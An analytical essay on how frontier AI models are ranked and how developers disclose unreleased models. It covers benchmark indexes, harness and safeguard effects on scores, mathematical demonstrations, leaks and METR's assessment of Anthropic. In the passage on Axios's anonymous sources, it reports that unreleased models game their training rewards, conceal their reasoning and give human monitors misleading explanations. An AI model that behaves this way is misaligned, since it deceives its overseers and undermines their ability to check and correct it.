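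The total can also hide very uneven scores. In one snapshot by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26, with scores of 41 for knowledge work, 19 for coding, 13 for science and 32 for general knowledge.

Artificial Analysis changes the tests as models outgrow them, which can alter the standings. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September, OpenAI's own table put it 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 and only 0.3 points ahead of the older GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.1.1 of the index. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revision with better sampling, a re-anchored rating scale and more robust grading of one coding test. Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now 4 points ahead of Sol. Five days later, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported Astra 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1. The models on sale were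 the same throughout, so changes to the index probably account for most of Astra's rise.

A third kind of ranking, the arena, has no answer key. A person sees two models' answers to the same request and votes for the better one, and the operator turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400)),

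so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes. The curve has the same shape as Epoch's, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. Arenas suit work such as design, where quality is partly a matter of taste. For the same reason a high rating may reflect a pleasing style more than ability. Epoch leaves Elo ratings out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis uses them for AA-Briefcase, where AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do most of the comparing. An extra 100 rating points there add 0.75 points to a model's total.

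The best-known case of selective reporting also comes from an arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a popular voting site, before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes the best result benefits from luck. If an arena measures 27 equally good variants, each with a standard error of 10 points, the top one will score about 20 points above its true level on average, enough to make an even contest look like a 53% win rate. The site's operators disputed some of the paper's claims.

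Developers now rely less on public voting arenas. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra, for example, include no arena results. Testing before launch continues in other forms. Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Fable 5 for Anthropic before its release, and Epoch's data include pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. A developer could still use early results to choose which version to launch, though there is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI did so. Luck has less effect on a fixed set of tests than on a few thousand votes, but outsiders don't learn how many versions a developer tried.

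### The standings in November 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra did not take first place on the Artificial Analysis index when OpenAI launched it on 17 November. Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, gives these scores, with each model at its highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index v5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
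| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |

GPT-6 Astra, only two and a half months old, tied with Sol at 57. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis described as a small gain over Carbon.

OpenAI's launch figures, by contrast, put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about 5% of the cost. It beat OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points, so Fable 5.2 was slightly behind that model too. On AA-3D, where people vote on three-dimensional scenes that models build from the same instructions, GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Fable 5.2 second.

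Both companies could therefore claim the lead with real evidence. Anthropic had the better average over nine tests that neither company ran, while OpenAI had the better score on one test that it ran itself and chose to publish. The nine-test average is stronger evidence of general capability, but a customer who wants an agent for long office tasks might reasonably care more about OpenAI's test.

The ECI doesn't settle the matter. In mid-November the highest score among 240 models was 173, about 12 points above the June leaders, a rise that would take nearly a year at the usual rate. Some of the rise may come from recalculating the scores, which raised Opus 4.5 by more than two points even though the model hadn't changed.

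### How test settings change the winner

Most leading models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. More reasoning usually helps and always takes more computing. OpenAI's tables report each model's best score at any effort setting, which shows what the model can do regardless of cost. The ECI gives one score per model, and Epoch's table lists GPT-5.5 at 158.6 for both low and extra-high effort.

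Once cost matters, the order can change. On 16 June Artificial Analysis (2026) published both the index score and the average cost of a task:

| Model and setting | Index v4.1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, with fallback | 60 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 56 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 55 | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, max | 44 | $0.04 |

Of these four models, Fable 5 was the best for a buyer with no spending limit, Opus 4.8 for one who would pay up to $2 a task, and GPT-5.5 for one who would pay up to $1. In September, Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost. If two models score the same, the developer of the one that needs much less computing probably has the better technology, but a ranking by score alone would not show this.

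Cost per task is still a rough measure of computing, because it depends on the price a developer chooses. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.00 per task on the index, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had cut its prices for input and output by 20%, and by more for text stored from earlier requests. The 20% cut alone would have lowered the cost to $4.99. The rest of the drop would have to come from the extra discount on stored text and the use of fewer tokens, the small pieces in which models read and write text.

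The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. It made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the model's score as 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. OpenAI published the higher figure and said in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to match real use better and that the changes don't target the benchmark.

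OpenAI has a fair point, since customers get those features too. But Claude Opus 5, which OpenAI's table puts at 30.2%, had no matching harness from Anthropic. Astra leads it by about 32 points on the standard result and by about 70 with the harness. The standard result is the right one for comparing models, because a 37-point effect from the harness would easily decide the winner between closer rivals.

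Limits on the length of a test can matter as much. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws discovered between June and August 2026, partly because models might have seen older ones in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to a 300-turn limit. At similar settings, Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which is about double but still far below Astra's score.

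Developers also decide which results to print. OpenAI's announcement calls Astra the world's most intelligent model and the best for software engineering. To its credit, it includes results that don't fit those claims:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 (Fable 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% (Fable 5.1) |
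| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 (Opus 5) |

Other rows are harder to judge. Several use OpenAI's internal tests, which nobody else can repeat, and many cells for rivals are blank. A blank cell can mean that a rival never published a score, OpenAI didn't run the test, or the rival's model refused to answer.

### When safeguards affect the score

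Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 for the public, with extra restrictions on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. When the safeguards flag a question, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead of Fable 5, so Fable 5's score depends partly on an older model.

How often the fallback occurs depends on the test. Anthropic says it occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis saw it in about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly in science questions, and in 9% of Humanity's Last Exam questions. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a rate of only 2% on simulated office work.

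Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam with the fallback, and Opus 4.8 alone scored a little over 7 points less, or about 46%. If the flagged questions were no harder than the others, Fable 5 must have scored about 53.7% on the questions it answered itself, so the fallback lowered its score by less than one point. If the safeguards had simply refused the 9% of questions that were flagged, the score would have been about 49%, and Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 would have shrunk to 3 points, even though the underlying model would have been just as good. The fallback's true reduction could be larger than this estimate if Fable 5 has its biggest advantage on the flagged questions.

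Testers have no common rule for this problem, and OpenAI itself has used several:

| Comparison | How the tester handled safeguards | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (OpenAI, September) | Turned them off for Astra; used scores from Mythos for Fable | Versions that ordinary customers can't use |
| HealthBench Professional (OpenAI, September) | Let Opus 5 answer what Fable 5.1 refused | The product with its fallback |
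| LifeSciBench, GeneBench Pro and MedChemBench (OpenAI, September) | Left Fable out because it refused most questions | Nothing, for Fable |
| Agents' Last Exam (OpenAI, November) | Dropped nine tasks on which a fallback answered for Fable 5.2 | The stronger model, on permitted tasks only |
| Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, June) | Counted the fallback's answers | The product with its fallback |

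Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and Fable 5.1 scored 30.4%. These scores are useful evidence about the two companies' technology, but they are useless to someone choosing a product, because the Astra that OpenAI launched in September refuses to write even a demonstration attack. Fable's missing scores on the three biology and chemistry tests can inform that choice, but they don't help compare the technology, because they reflect Anthropic's caution rather than a lack of ability.

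Dropping nine tasks, as OpenAI did in November, could help or hurt a rival. If a model solved 60% of the remaining 91 tasks on a 100-task exam, its score on the full exam would be 54.6% with the nine counted as failures and 63.6% with them counted as successes. On an exam of that size, the choice could nearly double a 5.5-point deficit or remove most of it but couldn't reverse the order, though it might on an exam with fewer tasks.

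Because of safeguards, a developer's willingness to release therefore affects its model's score as well as the release date. A developer that heavily restricts its public model will look further behind than its technology is. If it later loosens the safeguards, the score can rise without any new research.

Release decisions also affect the rankings by determining which models are available. In mid-June, Fable 5 was first on the Artificial Analysis index, but customers couldn't use it, and Opus 4.8 was the best model on sale. Epoch's table lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, without an ECI. The model doesn't appear in the record of leading models.

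### Checklist for comparing two released models

1. Write down the exact versions, settings and test dates, and check that customers can use both models now.
2. Take both scores from the same edition of the ranking. GPT-6 Astra had 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* has it at 57 on the current one.
3. Compare the models twice, once at their highest effort and once at the same cost per task.
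4. Use the same harness, tools, and limits on time and turns for both. If each developer supplies its own harness, report that result separately.
5. Score both models on the same tasks. Count refusals and fallback answers the same way for each, and give the result with and without them.
6. Prefer tests that an outsider ran on questions developers haven't seen, and find out why any cells are blank.
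7. Look at results by field before the total. If one model leads in coding and the other in science, the weights decide the winner.
8. Check whether the gap is larger than the uncertainty and whether it survived the last revision of the ranking.
9. Convert the gap into time. On the ECI, divide the difference in points by 14 to get a rough public lead in years, then ask how long each developer had the model before releasing it.

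## What developers disclose about unreleased models

Outsiders learn about models missing from the rankings through what the developer publishes, what its staff demonstrate and what leaks. The most useful disclosure would show when a company's staff first had a model at a capability level that outsiders could also look for in rivals' models.

### Test scores for a withheld model

When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a full system card, its first for a model without a general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the model with Opus 4.6, then the company's best released model, and with released models from OpenAI and Google.

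| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82% | 65.4% | 75.1% | 68.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 56.8% | 40.0% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad proofs) | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 94.3% |

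R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counted 17 leads for Mythos Preview in 18 comparisons, with a median lead of 13.1 points. That count includes Opus 4.6 as a competitor, and it is the only competitor in seven of the comparisons. Against OpenAI's and Google's models alone, Mythos Preview leads in 10 of 11 comparisons, by a median of 12.5 points, so excluding Opus 4.6 makes little difference. The size of the lead varies a lot, though. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, Mythos Preview leads Gemini by the equivalent of less than half a question.

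Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests itself and took most rival scores from the rivals' own publications. OpenAI had used a specialised harness for its Terminal-Bench score, so that comparison was inexact. Anthropic then tested both models with corrected tasks and a four-hour limit, using OpenAI's Codex software for GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview scored 92.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.3%, which widened the lead from 7 points to 17. On the olympiad, two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models, one of them Mythos Preview. Anthropic recorded the lowest score any judge gave, and the third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found nothing wrong with 58 of the 60 solutions.

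A model can also score well because it saw the answers in training. When Anthropic removed SWE-bench problems that the models had probably memorised, Mythos Preview's margin over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic left out another test, MMMU-Pro, because many of the test's images were in the training data and the company couldn't estimate the effect. Contamination tends to raise scores, so leaving the test out is a small sign of good faith.

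The scores are good evidence that Mythos Preview was well above the public frontier in coding. They are weaker evidence of a technical lead, because Anthropic compared an unreleased model with released ones. The Decoder had reported in March that OpenAI's next model, codenamed Spud, had already finished pretraining, and Anthropic had no scores for it. The card gives one of the two internal dates needed to establish a technical lead, 24 February, but staff had only an early version then. The final version, which produced the scores, came somewhat later.

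### "Model 2"

Anthropic published much less about its next internal models. Its risk report of August 2026 mentions a Model 1, broadly similar to the Mythos models, and a stronger Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the report calls Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, data generation and tasks it did with some independence. Anthropic had no plans to release it.

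Anthropic's description of Model 2 only loosely limits how capable it could be. Anthropic says, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the model is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" but that the jump is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. thezvi considers that earlier jump worth several release cycles, so Model 2 could be anywhere from a few weeks to many months of progress ahead of Mythos 5.

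Anthropic may not have been able to be much more precise. It said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. It also has conflicting incentives. If it had wanted to impress investors, it would have chosen stronger words than "noticeable improvement", but in a report about danger it has a reason to play down its models' capabilities.

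Outside review helps only partly with such reports. METR reviewed the February edition in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and found no fault with how Anthropic had presented its evidence, but said that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

Model 2 is poor evidence that Anthropic has become less willing to release models. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Staff use Model 2 heavily, so "exploratory" may somewhat understate its role, but the same capability may reach customers in a later model.

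### Mathematical results

Mathematics is convenient for demonstrating an unreleased model because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model. Companies increasingly publish proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the code states the theorem mathematicians meant and contains no hidden assumptions.

OpenAI's first famous demonstration of this kind came in July 2025, when an experimental model reached gold-medal level on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, the model worked under the contestants' time limits without internet access or calculators, but OpenAI graded the answers itself and announced the result before the date the organisers had requested. Team members told Scientific American that they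 let the model reason for hours near the end of the project and saw surprising gains. The result therefore reflects the computing power used on each answer as well as the quality of the model.

In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians. Researchers sometimes prompted the model to refine its reasoning. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers all ten problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the proofs were probably correct and that experts rejected one OpenAI had been confident about. This result is more informative than five selected successes would be, because OpenAI didn't choose the problems and reported on all of them.

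OpenAI announced a far more ambitious result on 8 September 2026. It said an internal model had proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether this could happen. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and still in training.

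OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about how it found the Navier–Stokes proof. After hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, it set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. Groups of agents, which were copies of the model that could run code and message one another, tried different versions of each problem. One group solved a related question about fluids without friction, so OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

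Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the proof's Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct, though they found the 166-page paper very hard to read (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

It is harder to say how much of the achievement is due to the new model. The successful search used about 130 billion tokens of output, which NPR estimates would cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices. OpenAI hasn't reported giving GPT-6 Astra the same budget and hints, which would be the obvious comparison. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) adds that the solution relied heavily on a strategy by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge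 of Anthropic had built on the same strategy, using a variety of AI models, to solve closely related problems. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

According to the announcement, training of the new model began on 28 August. OpenAI released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so it had a stronger model inside the company within days of that launch. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the new model as unreleased on 29 November, almost three months later.

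### 722 manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, judged some results significant enough to publish, and grouped them into 372 families. Most came from one fixed procedure, except for some that include work on the Riemann zeta function, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, far less than the work on Navier–Stokes took.

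These results are less certain. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem in one attempt as unverified until they can replicate them with a released model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A Lean check can't verify those claims because it tests only the proof, not how the model found it.

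On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge, working with Claude, released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page explanation. The explanation includes a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude then supplied the most surprising step.

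Experts are optimistic about this proof but hadn't finished checking it when they commented. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* quotes James Maynard of Oxford as "98 or 99 percent certain" that it is right. An independent project had begun checking the code. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement didn't name the version of Claude. The claim that it was unreleased comes from the anonymously sourced Axios report of 24 November, as described by Yeni Şafak.

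| Demonstration | Problems attempted | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical olympiad, July 2025 | 6 | OpenAI graded the answers itself |
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | At least five proofs probably correct, one wrong |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | All six open Millennium problems and a few others | Lean code compiles; mathematicians broadly accept the proof |
| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | About 4,000 | Lean versions for about 42% of main results; three manuscripts withdrawn |
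| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 1 announced | Lean code published; outside checks begun |

In the last three rows, each company is ahead on one famous problem, but the human help and computing differed too much for either result to rank the models. OpenAI's October manuscripts include a claim that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis rules out zeros with real part above 1/2, so Alpöge's result is much stronger if it holds. On Navier–Stokes, however, OpenAI went further than Alpöge and Buckmaster.

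### What companies choose not to show

Developers choose which results to announce, so impressive results can come from a weak model that had many tries. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, presents "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra. The programmer Willison (2026) understood that each result cost under $2,000 and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. If the model solved every problem it tried, the ten results cost under $20,000 in total. If it solved one in a hundred, it tried about 1,000 problems at a cost of perhaps $2 million.

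OpenAI's October release was better in this respect because it gave the number of problems. If each family counts as one solved problem, the model solved 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%. This figure is rough because a family may contain several results and OpenAI left out those it considered minor. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, each published family took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, including failed attempts. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Infobae also reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, which could raise its success rate if it chose easier ones.

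Google, xAI and Meta have disclosed less about their unreleased models, but they may still have models stronger than those they have released. Anthropic said nothing publicly about Mythos Preview in early March, when its staff were already using it. The public found out by accident, about a month after staff started using the model.

Silence is still weak evidence that a company has no stronger model, and its strength depends on how likely the company would be to reveal one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a much stronger internal model, and that such a company would reveal it 30% of the time. After hearing nothing, the observer should lower the estimate to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5), or about 41%. If the company would reveal it 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 9%. Nobody outside Google knows how likely it would be to reveal such a model, and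 that likelihood may change when a company plans to raise money or fears a regulator.

### Leaks and anonymous sources

The public first heard of Mythos in March 2026, after a default setting in Anthropic's content management system exposed nearly 3,000 internal files. They included two drafts of the same launch post, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara. The Decoder reports that Anthropic promised "dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity in the drafts. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a model it considered a "step change".

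The leaked documents were drafts of a press release, so their praise for the model was promotional, even though the company didn't mean people to see them. The admission about serving costs is more credible. The scores that Anthropic published in April supported the drafts' main claim, with a gain of 24 points over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro.

Mills's 24 November report for Axios relies on people instead of documents. Her sources described models that game their training rewards, conceal their reasoning and give human monitors misleading explanations. Business Today adds that Anthropic delayed pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, which is a more concrete sign of concern than an employee's opinion.

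With more than two dozen sources, Mills is unlikely to have been misled about the general mood. But many of the sources may have seen the same few internal results, so their accounts can't be counted as separate measurements. Alarmed employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. And staff at one company usually can't test the other's internal models, so even accurate accounts from both wouldn't show which is ahead. Mills's report includes no test scores that could show when a model reached a given level of capability.

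### Whether withholding is publicity

Refusing to sell a model can be good advertising for it. AInauten's *‘Too powerful for the public’*, a summary of a press article, reports that sceptics dismissed Anthropic's stated reasons for withholding Mythos as hype meant to attract investment. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's manuscripts may serve a similar purpose by making the company seem close to human-level AI before it goes public.

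R&D World reports a more specific criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who noted that Anthropic hadn't compared Mythos Preview with static analysis tools, the established programs that search source code for flaws without running it. Anthropic also gave no false-positive rate for any cybersecurity benchmark. If a tool finds 50 real flaws and raises 5,000 false alarms, engineers have to read about 100 reports for each real flaw, and a count of its discoveries wouldn't show this.

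Both omissions weaken the claim that Mythos would transform computer security. They matter less for the claim that it was better than other AI models, because that comparison doesn't involve static analysis tools. False alarms also matter less when a model has to write a working attack, as in some of Anthropic's tests, because a successful attack proves that the flaw exists. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government bodies.

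The best reply to the charge of hype is that Anthropic soon sold models of the same class. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported in May that the company credited "swift progress" on safeguards for the planned release. Fable 5 came out in June and ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index. If Anthropic had exaggerated its earlier model's ability, customers could have found out by using a similar one two months later.

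The release doesn't show why Anthropic waited, however. According to the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it to withhold the model, so it chose to do so. R&D World argues that a shortage of chips probably influenced the decision. Three days before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had stopped letting subscribers use Claude through outside agent software, and the head of its coding product said that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully". The Claude website had been down for about 27 hours over 90 days (98.73% uptime), while Google's Gemini, which runs on Google's own cloud, had only two incidents in that period. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is consistent with the serving cost in the leaked drafts.

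The claim that Anthropic exaggerated its model's abilities is hard to reconcile with the claim that it withheld the model because it was short of chips. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve a model that customers would have rushed to buy, then the model was good. A sceptic who prefers the chip explanation should doubt that Anthropic withheld the model out of caution, but should accept the test scores it reported.

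Alpöge's announcement came one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which raised $81 billion. He called the timing "horrible" and denied the "obvious cynical view" of it. The announcement came too late to increase the offer price. Alarming stories also don't reliably please investors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the day the Axios report appeared, though share prices move for many reasons.

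Companies could dispel much of the suspicion about their claims by letting outsiders check them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits. OpenAI's warnings may still be sincere, but its opposition to audits makes them harder to verify.

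### How costly each disclosure would be to fake

The table starts with the disclosures that would be hardest to fake. The order is a judgement, and the middle rows are close.

| Disclosure | What faking it would involve | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof in Lean | Getting a false theorem past a checker that anyone can run | Failed attempts, computing and human help |
| System card for a model that partners already use | Publishing scores that more than 40 organisations might contradict | Rivals' internal models |
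| Answers to a fixed set of outside problems | Hiding human help, or hoping that experts miss errors | Ability in other fields |
| Proofs without Lean code | Risking embarrassment when specialists find the errors | Failed attempts, and which proofs are right |
| Description in a risk report | Misleading readers who mostly can't check | The size of the improvement |
| Leaked draft | Staging an embarrassing security failure, though exaggerating in the draft is free | Whether the company believed its own draft |
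| Anonymous account | Very little for a single source, more for two dozen | Scores and dates |
| Post on social media | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

Social media ranks last as a source because of an episode in October 2025. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

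The Mythos system card is more useful for comparing companies than the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result, although the proof is the hardest disclosure to fake. The proof is close to certain, but it covers one problem and came from a search that no other model has repeated at the same scale. The system card requires more trust, but it covers many tasks on which rivals also have scores. Once a rival releases a model that matches those scores, outsiders can at least work out how much time passed between Anthropic's internal date and the rival's release.

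## What outside evaluators have found inside the companies

A company decides what goes into its own system cards and risk reports, but outside evaluators with access to its records can study models it has said little about and find out when staff began using them. METR had this kind of access at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November.

### How METR examined Anthropic

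METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether a bottleneck was likely to end it soon. thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data it could see, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that AI agents had spent on them
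- historical figures on training compute and on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms
- staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents over time
- internal surveys of how much AI helped each team, and documents about research that AI had done on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics

Anthropic withheld a small number of items that it considered too sensitive even for METR.

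Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could use the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees. This date is very close to the internal date in the formula for a public lead, and it exists even for models that are never released. It is especially useful for comparing developers because an evaluator who has it can put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

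METR didn't try the unreleased models itself and, according to Brinsa, didn't ask to. It relied on scores Anthropic had measured, and the two researchers who helped it most were Anthropic employees. Anthropic could in principle have misled METR, but this would have been difficult because false scores would also have had to fit the figures on training, spending and code, as well as what the interviewed staff said.

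METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though ETV Bharat notes that AI companies give it model access and tokens. It also had no obvious desire for the result it got, and thezvi writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### Models 2, 3 and 4

The assessment covered three recent models that Anthropic had not released, plus one from 2022. The Indian Express reports the months in which their training ended. The last column shows the minimum time each recent model had gone unreleased, assuming training ended on the last possible day.

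| Model | Training ended | Time unreleased by 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | July 2026 | At least 97 days |
| Model 3 | August–September 2026 | At least 36 days |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026 | At least 5 days |

These waits are short compared with the six months that OpenAI held back GPT-4. But Anthropic finished three models in about four months. At that rate, a company can develop several models internally during a wait of a few months, and a ranking of released models does not include them.

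Anthropic had said only that Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. METR's chart of benchmark scores also plots the internal models, but Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give about the acceleration.

Informal Slack polls of employees provide a much rougher comparison. In October, employees estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, they would describe individual work, not the company's progress. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for the training run.

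### How much faster Anthropic is improving

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which includes its unreleased models. METR's main estimate is that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR described this as making as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

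The interval understates METR's uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

This assumption matters because nobody can directly check whether going from 150 to 151 on the index is as big an improvement as going from 130 to 131. If each point gained since October 2025 represented 58% as much progress as an earlier point, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to 1.1, and the acceleration would nearly disappear. If recent points represented more progress than earlier ones, the true acceleration would be higher than 1.9.

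METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Some members disagreed.

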